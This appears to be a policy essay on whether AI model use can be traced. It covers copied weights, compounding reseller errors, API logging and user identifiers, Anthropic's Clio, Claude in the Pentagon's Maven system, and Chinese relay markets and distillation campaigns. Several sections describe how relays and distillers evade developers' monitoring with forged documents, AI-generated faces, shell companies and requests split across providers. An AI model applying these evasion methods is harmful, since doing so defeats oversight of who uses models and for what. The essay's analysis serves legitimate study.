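A quantity check works on ore or grain because a seller can't pass on more than it has. Similarly, an inspector with a delivery list can notice when a smuggler has taken a server from a warehouse. Copying a model's weights, however, leaves the original intact, so someone with a single copy can supply any number of people. If 1,000 people download an open-weight model and each makes ten more copies, 11,000 copies are in circulation besides the publisher's own, but the publisher's counter shows only 1,000 downloads.

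Copying also makes partial success less useful. An agency that intercepts 99 of 100 smuggled servers keeps 99% of that computing power from the buyers, but if it intercepts 99 of 100 illicit copies of a model, whoever has the last copy can replace the rest in an afternoon. Recalls have the same problem, since a user can delete one copy in front of an inspector and keep another.

Identifiers are also easily lost. A developer can publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file, so that anyone can confirm that a copy is exact. But fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so tracing the modified model's ancestry depends on what the person who changed it records. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that information about models' origins is scattered across academic papers and the file-sharing sites Hugging Face and GitHub, and that nobody enforces complete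 records. Tests of the model itself, called fingerprints, may recover some of the missing information.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights to encryption software. In the 1990s, American law classed strong encryption with weapons and limited its sale abroad. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared the code, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. People usually conclude from this that export controls work badly on software that can be copied for almost nothing.

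Running a copy still takes hardware, however, which many users may not have. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 1,400 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Most people who want to use it will have to go through a cloud company, which has an account and billing records for each customer. Smaller models don't require a cloud company. Gomes points out that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them.

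### How accuracy falls with each firm

Even a host with excellent data has to rely on other firms to find out who the final user is. Suppose the name of a clinic has to pass through five firms to reach the developer. Each firm passes on accurate information 90% of the time, an invented figure, and a mistake at one firm has nothing to do with mistakes at the others. The chance that the whole record is accurate is then

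0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. To get the whole record right 90% of the time, each firm would need to be about 98% accurate, since 0.98^5 ≈ 0.90.

The calculation assumes that the firms' errors are independent. If they always fell on the same records, perhaps because the firms all used the same faulty software, 90% of records would be accurate from end to end. If no two errors fell on the same record, only 50% would be. Independence is a reasonable assumption for honest mistakes, such as a mistyped account number.

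It isn't reasonable for deliberate evasion. A forbidden user looks for the reseller that asks the fewest questions, and that reseller may supply a false name every time. Suppose 50 of a developer's 1,000 final users are hiding behind false names, and each of the five firms is otherwise 98% accurate. The developer would have correct records for about 859 of the 950 honest users and for none of the other 50. An auditor who sampled the records at random would find about 86% of them accurate, but they would be useless for finding forbidden users. The other firms would also copy the false name correctly, so their records would agree with one another.

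Extra checks have the same weakness. If two firms each miss 10% of false identities independently, only 1% get past both. But if both firms check the same passport scan, a forgery that fools the first will probably fool the second, and close to 10% get through. The second check may add nothing if the same people own both firms, as often happened with exporters and trading companies in Rwanda's coltan trade.

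### Does the comparison hold?

Researchers disagree about how far lessons from older systems apply to AI, and much of the debate concerns nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. One of them, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), proposes using serial numbers and site visits to track AI chips, roughly as inspectors account for uranium.

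Chips meet several of the five conditions fairly well. According to Sastry and colleagues, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one. Testing is harder, because chips don't emit radiation that border detectors could pick up.

The analogy is much weaker for model weights, as the same paper concedes. Someone who learns how a nuclear weapon works still needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to make, whereas someone who downloads a trained model has the finished product without the expensive training. Sastry and colleagues would therefore concentrate on the chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also sees a parallel between accounting for uranium and accounting for chips, but says it is unclear whether inspecting enough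 AI infrastructure would be affordable. Tracking chips could help with large training runs and with models as big as Kimi K3, but would do almost nothing about a small model on a laptop.

Critics also object that AI is too general. A licensing officer can judge whether the stated purpose for an anti-tank missile makes sense because the missile has few uses, whereas one account can use a language model to draft a hospital letter and a fraudulent email within a minute. Williams and colleagues partly answer this objection with an example from the chemicals trade. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that can also be used in bombs, so EU law requires suppliers to verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious transactions. This shows that sellers can screen buyers even when a product has many innocent uses. An API host can do more than a chemical supplier because it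 can also monitor use after the sale, but a developer that publishes a model's weights has no point of sale at which to screen users.

A legal objection is that API access doesn't transfer anything. Tech Policy Press noted after the Fable order that export rules were developed for separate transfers of an identifiable item, not for a service that anyone can call at any time. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights, and that American regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

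The government could reply that distillation lets users extract much of a model's ability through its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the government's legal authority plausible. The dispute affects who may order a host to act, but it doesn't make API use harder to trace. A host can observe a service while a customer uses it, whereas an exporter usually can't observe a machine after delivery.

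The older systems' poor record is another reason for doubt. IMPACT, a non-profit that works on natural resources, describes the results of tracing diamonds, gold and the 3T minerals as mixed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that chip export controls assume someone can verify who uses the chips after the sale, but don't make this possible. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without providing a model to copy, because it can show why a method failed elsewhere. That seems right for tracing. The coltan trade, for example, is a good reason not to let each host check its customers' volumes in isolation.

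Gomes also worries that restricting access will push people towards tools nobody monitors. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey suggests that some employees break bans, but it is weak evidence that people would switch to private copies of open models, because public tools often run on a host's servers.

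Gomes also argues that controls on AI hardware can be useful without covering every chip, just as door locks are useful even though they don't stop every burglar. Partial tracing is also useful for warning users about a defect, since each clinic that gets the warning is better off. It is much less useful for keeping a model away from someone, because that person needs only one copy.

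## What can a developer see when its model is used through an API?

A developer that hosts its model on its own servers and sells access directly gets the fullest view of use that anyone in the chain can have. It knows who pays, handles every request, and decides what data to keep. When customers buy access through another company, as many do, the developer may see much less.

### Accounts, volumes and contents

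Opening an account normally gives the host the customer organisation's name, a contact and a means of payment. Some developers can ask for more. Anthropic's terms for schools require customers to answer reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic also runs identity checks in which a Claude user submits an identity document and a selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as to review an appeal. These details identify the account holder but not the doctor who uses the note-taking app.

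Each request then specifies the model and includes a key that links it to the account. The host can break down token counts by type of work. OpenAI's developer reference lists separate usage reports for text, images, speech, transcription and web searches, among others. An account that buys a lot of transcription and sends a similar number of text requests might well belong to a dictation app, but a call centre could produce the same pattern.

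The contents of a request are much more informative. From the note-taking app's instructions and transcripts, the host could work out that the product is medical, and probably which country and specialty it serves. It still couldn't see whether the doctor signed the draft, corrected it or threw it away. An insurer reviewing old visits, or a software company testing its product with actors, could send the same request, so the host has to infer the final use.

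Prompts and responses also don't stay on file for long. *Preview* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 email in which Google told customers that it would log prompts and responses from its paid Gemini API for 55 days, mainly to detect abuse. If the clinic discovered on 5 March that a note from 5 January had left out an allergy, a host with that policy would have deleted its copy four days earlier. The app builder may have its own records. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes project logs that last up to 55 days by default, and customers can save selected logs in datasets with no set time limit.

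Hosts mostly use software for the first review of API use. Google's *Abuse monitoring* says that automated systems scan Gemini API use for policy breaches, such as hate speech or dangerous content, and describes manual checks for projects that repeatedly look suspicious. A project is a division of a customer's account, so on its own it identifies the customer but not which of the customer's users typed the prompt.

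### Can the host tell one user from another?

An application builder can attach a code to each request so that the host can distinguish the application's users. OpenAI calls this code a safety identifier and recommends it for products in which individual people interact with a model, but doesn't require it. The builder is supposed to send a hash of the user's email address or internal ID rather than the original. For visitors who haven't signed in, OpenAI accepts a code for the session instead.

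Suppose 400 doctors use the note-taking app and each sends 30 requests a day, for a total of 12,000. Someone then steals a doctor's password and sends another 2,000 requests a day through the app. The host sees only an unremarkable 17% rise in the customer's traffic, unless the requests carry identifiers, in which case it can also see that one code is attached to more than 60 times as many requests as the average user's.

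Supplying these codes can keep a builder from losing access to the model because of one user. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI sends a warning, and if they continue, usually for more than seven days, it can cut off the whole organisation. With a code, OpenAI can block only the user responsible. But the builder has to stop that user from opening a new account in the app, because a new account normally means a new code. The builder also has to send the code separately through each of OpenAI's APIs, since it doesn't carry over between them. And because different apps may hash different things, one person who uses two apps will often look like two people.

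Anthropic has a similar field for a user ID. Customers can choose whether to send it, according to Anthropic's advice on safeguards. *Class*, an Anthropic reference page for programmers, says to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers.

Anthropic could learn more through a newer feature, still in beta, that lets a platform register each of its customers and attach the resulting profile number to requests. In Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, an "application" profile represents an individual user of a product built on the API, and a "passthrough" profile represents a company to which the platform resells access. This is one of the few places where the developers' documentation provides a separate field for a second layer of the chain.

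| Identifier | What the builder can send | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety identifier | A code for each user or session | No, but OpenAI recommends it |
| Anthropic user ID | A code for each user | No |
| Anthropic user profile | The type of customer, its name, country, sign-up date and account status, and hashes of its name and email address | No, and every detail within it is optional |

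Anthropic's sample code creates a profile with no details. New profiles count as "application" unless the platform specifies otherwise, so a careless reseller could register a company as if it were a single person. Anthropic's *User Profiles* states that the company doesn't verify the details platforms supply, so a profile, like the buyer's statement in export control, records what someone has chosen to declare.

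The profiles include a way around this problem. A platform can generate a link that takes its customer to Anthropic's verification portal, and the profile can then show whether Anthropic has approved, rejected or not yet decided on a "trust grant", such as one for cybersecurity work. The final customer deals with the developer directly, so the answer doesn't have to pass through every firm in between. That would help with customers who want something from Anthropic, but someone who wants to remain unknown won't follow the link, and the operator of a relay that forwards many people's requests can attach any codes they choose.

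### Buying through a cloud company or a routing service

When a cloud company hosts the model, the cloud company, rather than the developer, holds most of the records described above. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* say that the technology behind Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI does not give Anthropic access to customers' inputs or outputs there.

The terms make an exception for what Anthropic calls Covered Models. Anthropic may keep and review inputs and outputs from these models, even on a cloud platform and even if it has agreed with the customer to retain nothing. An apparently earlier version of the terms has no such exception, so Anthropic seems to have decided that it needs to see more of how its most capable models are used.

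Google's documentation shows how the exception works in practice. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out different rules for different models:

- For most of Google's own models, software looks for suspicious activity, and Google may then log the prompts for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.
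- For a version of Gemini 4 that is more permissive about cybersecurity work, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own environment.
- For other companies' models that Google classes as "Advanced AI", it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days. The list includes all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos and several of OpenAI's GPT models.

Customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must also let Google share this data with Anthropic. These rules don't cover most use of the Claude Opus and Sonnet models. If a hospital group moved its app from Claude Opus to Claude Fable 5 on the same cloud, with the same contract and doctors, Anthropic would go from seeing none of the transcripts to having access to all of them for a month.

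Under a zero-retention agreement, the host doesn't store prompts and answers after it has replied. It still knows the account and the number of tokens, which it needs for billing, and it can run automatic checks while it handles the request. But it can't go back later to find out what a customer was doing. According to Google Cloud, some developers offer such agreements for certain Advanced AI models, though the developer must approve each project's exemption from the logging rules.

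A routing service creates a different gap in what the developer can see. The app builder sends its requests to the router, which forwards them to the model the builder has chosen. The model's developer receives the contents, but if the router uses its own account, the only name the developer sees is the router's. Vercel, which runs such a service, lets builders add an identifier of up to 64 characters for each user. The developer could then tell two users apart without knowing which app either was using.

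| Route to the model | Whose account the developer sees | Contents the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The customer's | Everything, for as long as it keeps logs |
| Developer's own API with zero retention | The customer's | Nothing after the reply |
| Claude Opus on Google Cloud, in ordinary use | Depends on what Google shares | None |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Depends on what Google shares | Everything, for up to 30 days |
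| Routing service with its own account | The router's | Everything, unless a retention agreement applies |

The company that bills the customer doesn't always run the servers. Amazon also sells a version of Anthropic's platform that Anthropic operates itself, outside Amazon's network. A customer could pay Amazon for Claude either way, but the requests would go to Anthropic's machines only if the customer used this version.

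### Fine-tunes that stay with the host

With hosted fine-tuning, the host can also link each later request to the model's origin. OpenAI has given fine-tuned models names that combine the base model, the customer's organisation and a code for the training job. The customer has to include that name in every request, so OpenAI can tell from a single log entry which model was used, which base model it came from and which organisation had it fine-tuned.

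This makes warnings and recalls much easier. If a developer discovers a defect in one version of its base model, it can list every fine-tune made from that version on its servers and every account that has used one recently. It can also switch a fine-tune off for everyone, because no other copy exists.

The data used to fine-tune a model may reveal the model's purpose better than the requests do. If the app builder uploads 3,000 transcripts with finished cardiology notes, the host can guess what the model is for. Once the model has learned the format, the builder can stop sending long instructions with each request, and the requests alone then reveal less about the product.

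The developer gets these advantages only if it is the host. Anthropic's older terms for Bedrock covered fine-tuning, but the company did not expect access to customers' prompts or outputs. A bank could have fine-tuned a Claude model on Amazon's servers and used it for a year, and only Amazon and the bank would have had the records of what the model was for.

### Summarising logs without reading them

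A large developer receives far too many conversations for its staff to read, and most customers wouldn't want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's alternative, a system of the same name that uses Claude to summarise how people use Claude. The model first extracts a few facts from each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software groups conversations with similar topics, and the model writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. The model then arranges the groups into broader categories. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size, so a single patient's visit shouldn't appear as a separate category.

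The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. They then ran it on a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. Web and mobile app development accounted for more than 10% of them, education for more than 7%, and business strategy and operations for almost 6%.

Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that was using Claude to write spam meant to raise websites in search results. None of the individual conversations broke the rules, but the accounts' prompts were so similar that they stood out as a group. Someone reading one conversation at a time would probably have missed them.

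Anthropic has since used the same method for regular reports on the economy. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched more than four million Claude.ai conversations to a US government list of occupational tasks. Software development and writing made up nearly half of all use. The study covered people chatting with Claude directly, so it shows little about products built on the model.

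The September 2025 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, McCrory, Tamkin and colleagues, added a million transcripts from the API. In 77% of these, the customer's software handed the model a whole task, compared with about half of the conversations on Claude.ai. This fits with API customers building the model into automated processes, in which a person may never see the answers.

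The sample came from Anthropic's own API, so it left out customers who reach Claude through Bedrock or Google Cloud. Those customers may well differ from the rest, since banks and hospitals often prefer to keep their data with a cloud company they already use. The categories also describe tasks, so a report can show what share of requests involved summarising medical records, but not how many clinics were behind them or which apps they used. OpenAI's best-known study of this type, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), also used automatic classification. It found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, but it covered consumer accounts, not the API.

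Most developers publish less than this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 40, but the drop partly reflects new indicators and newly included companies, so it doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index measures only what companies publish, so a company with a low score may have detailed logs that it doesn't share, or it may not have them, which is quite possible if its model is sold mostly through cloud companies.

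### Claude in the Maven system

The US military's use of Claude is the best-documented case of a developer that couldn't see how its model was being used. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International reported that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children.

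US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract, to help choose targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven used Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. This pace explains why critics doubt that human review was thorough, though it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because staff can work on many at once.

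Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here".

As The Next Web points out, the two statements are hard to reconcile. Amodei may have been relying on the military's stated procedure for approving strikes, which describes what officers are supposed to do, not necessarily what they did at Minab. To find out what happened there, someone would need Maven's records of what the model received, what it produced and who approved the target.

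A federal court later explained why Anthropic had no such records. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) lists as undisputed that the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partner platforms since March 2025. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and this monitoring can't block anything. Anthropic's limits on military use are only contractual. It has no technical means of enforcing them and can't directly see how the military uses the model.

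The government first justified its measures against Anthropic partly on the theory that the company had a back door into its models on military systems. It later backed away from that theory, and the court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. Without that access, Anthropic cannot check whether the military keeps to the contract.

Palantir was in a better position to know because it was the Pentagon's main channel to Claude, as Mathews (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’*. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp, Palantir's CEO, told Mathews in March. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the Minab strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report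 in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review said that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. That account doesn't establish whether Claude or another part of Maven produced the error. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By then Palantir had made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, as TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports.

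A developer without logs can ask the intermediary firm how its model is used, but that can be risky too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, alleged that Palantir told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denies this and says it has discussed only routine technical matters with partners, never the use of Claude in specific operations. If Michael's account is accurate, Palantir passed Anthropic's question on to the customer, which helped start a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

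### The dispute over contractual limits

By then, the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about what the contract should allow. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

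Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. Karp largely takes the Pentagon's side. He told Mathews that he favours limits on domestic agencies' use of AI but thinks the military should have "wide license", because America's adversaries will build and use the same tools. He also said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had no plans to use the products on Americans.

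Anthropic refused the clause on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The strike on Minab came one day after the president's order, while Claude was reportedly still running inside Maven.

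Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It added that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI vendors. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that Hegseth had acted within his powers under a 2018 law on government supply-chain security. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

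## How is API access resold to hidden users?

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but Chinese programmers, students and companies use it through relays, services that forward many people's requests to a model through accounts registered under other names. Chinese users call them transfer stations. The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to American models.

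### Suppliers, relays and buyers

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), which draws on desk research and informal conversations, describes a market with several layers, where few participants work in more than one or two. Suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk, and others provide the phone numbers and payment cards needed to sign up. A relay operator pools these accounts, takes payment in yuan, and replaces any account that the model developer bans. The customers include individual programmers, companies, smaller resellers, and application builders that put the model into their own products. When the customer is an application builder, both the app and the relay hide the app's users from the model developer.

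A relay does much the same technical job as a legitimate aggregator such as OpenRouter, but the two differ in what they disclose. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) classify a service as a "shadow API" if it sells access through its own credentials, doesn't document where it sends requests, and gets around the developer's regional limits. Of the 17 such services they found, 15 had individual operators who gave no clear information about their identity, and only one had a valid company registration.

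Suppose a relay has 200 customers and spreads their requests across 50 accounts. The accounts look like 50 customers to the developer, but none of them is an actual user. One person's requests may be spread across all 50 accounts, and each account may contain requests from all 200 people. If the developer bans one account, the relay loses 2% of its capacity but probably keeps all its customers.

Most people who use resold access are ordinary users doing everyday work. In papers from two major AI conferences in 2024, Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects whose published code called a language model's API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. A wider search found 187 papers that used the 17 shadow API services, mostly written by researchers in places such as China where model developers restrict access.

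### What buyers pay and what they get

Qian says a common price is one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens and puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, one yuan is about 14 cents, or 86% off. Vectoral's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* mentions a cheaper package that offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $61), or less than two cents on the dollar. Vectoral gives the rate as $0.13, apparently without converting the yuan. These are advertised prices, so they don't show how much people bought or whether they got what they paid for.

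Part of the discount comes from getting API access cheaply or through theft. Operators exploit promotional credits, split flat-rate subscriptions among several people, and sometimes use accounts opened with stolen cards. They can also save money by sending requests to a cheaper model without telling customers.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this at three of the 17 services by comparing answers from 24 model endpoints with those from the official versions. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity test, and another three differed substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API but around 37% through the three relays. A failed test suggests that the relay substituted another model but doesn't prove it, and the 24 endpoints may not be typical of the market.

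Substitution also makes backward tracing unreliable. A researcher who reports results from "Gemini" may have used a different model, in which case Google's logs would have no record of the work.

Operators can also sell the logs. A relay can save every prompt and answer that passes through it, and records of a capable model doing real programming work are useful for training other models. Qian reported that Chinese developers described the logs as the main source of profit, but couldn't verify that operators were selling them systematically. Later evidence suggests that at least some logs are sold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and trained on them, and that the transcripts came from users who reached Claude through intermediaries.

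### How many relays are there?

The best count of relay servers comes from Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data. The count later grew to more than 80,000, though some of those relays may have closed since.

Both figures count servers and can't be converted into a number of users or businesses, because one operator can run many servers and a server might handle requests for one small team or for thousands of customers. Nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two related programs that anyone can download. That may partly reflect which relays were easiest to recognise, and the scan could have missed others.

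Traffic is a better indicator of how much relays are used. In one cluster of 304 relays on rented American servers, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7 terabytes over eight days in late August. Seventeen relays connected directly to Anthropic's API, sending about 81 gigabytes and receiving about 1.4 gigabytes.

The researchers thought this lopsided traffic could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying. They couldn't read the prompts or answers, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was using the answers for distillation. The ratio is weak evidence of distillation because ordinary coding would also produce lopsided traffic, since programming tools often resend long files and earlier messages with each request.

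### Anthropic's account of distillation campaigns

Relays also serve some very large customers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One relay network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

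In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September report gave much higher figures and added more companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
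| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The growth since February could reflect better detection as well as heavier use. The figures aren't counts of training examples, since Zhipu, for instance, used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

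Anthropic could identify these users because their traffic was so heavy and repetitive. According to the February account, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

A small user is much harder to pick out. The September report describes an account that turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Much of the work could serve medicine as well as weapons research. Anthropic found this customer because of the application's subject, so someone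 working on a less alarming subject could easily have gone unnoticed.

In other cases, the users didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from customers of its Kimi models to Claude, then displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about a single person.

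According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar and exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. If these accounts are right, neither the developer's customer list nor the user's own records would have shown who was using which model. Anthropic could work this out only by reading what people had sent.

### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic's September report covers the same companies except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

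According to the advisory, the companies reached the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, relays, and aggregators that automatically obscure details about users. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. By spreading requests across these routes, they kept any one provider from seeing everything they were doing.

The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare activity. Suppose a company sends 900,000 requests a day, split evenly among three providers, and uses 1,000 accounts at each. Each account then sends 300 requests a day, which might look normal for a busy programmer. If the providers compared their records, they might find that all 3,000 accounts used similar prompts or the same few payment cards.

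Providers can compare only the data they receive and keep. An aggregator that strips out user details leaves them little to match, and a host with a zero-retention agreement has no old prompts to search. Sharing customers' prompts with competitors would also raise privacy problems, though providers could exchange account details or technical signals instead. Anthropic says it already shares such signals with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

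The agencies also recommend improving detection of unusual accounts and subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. Changing the answers could make them less useful for training, but a legitimate customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

Some of the advisory's details are questionable. It says DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wasn't released until September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used it for a later version, or the agencies may have combined separate periods. The error doesn't refute the broader accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory to determine which distilled model contributed to which DeepSeek model.

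### The replies from China

China's government rejected the advisory the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a normal technique that American companies also used, including on Chinese models. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

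DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the February accusations (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). Alibaba didn't immediately respond in June either, according to a report carried by Euronext. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, offered a fuller defence in an interview with the state-owned Global Times, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" to protect its lead (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

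Both American accounts accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to covert access and fake user accounts. The ministries' replies don't address these objections in any detail. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, has lobbied for tighter export controls, and bases its figures on its own logs.

### What identity checks and regional bans have changed

Anthropic has made direct access from China harder in stages. Registration already required a foreign phone number and payment card. In September 2025, the company barred any business more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the business operated. In April 2026, it began asking some users to verify their identity with a document and a selfie.

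These measures stopped some simple workarounds, such as signing up through a foreign subsidiary. But the identity checks are selective, and Qian could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering one. Suppliers have responded with forged documents, AI-generated faces, and people in poorer countries who are paid to complete the checks. Other suppliers use API keys stolen from legitimate customers.

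Hidden users get API access in much the same ways that buyers evade export controls. A forged identity resembles a forged end-use certificate, and closer checking may expose it. A real person who sells a verified account is more like a front company that orders servers for someone else. The account holder's identity is genuine, but someone else uses the model. According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up a shell company, with no obvious links to it, to run a relay that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that the purpose was to collect users' exchanges for training.

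A relay depends on the host for every answer, unlike a front company that has already received a server. Each request gives the host another chance to notice something odd and cut off the account.

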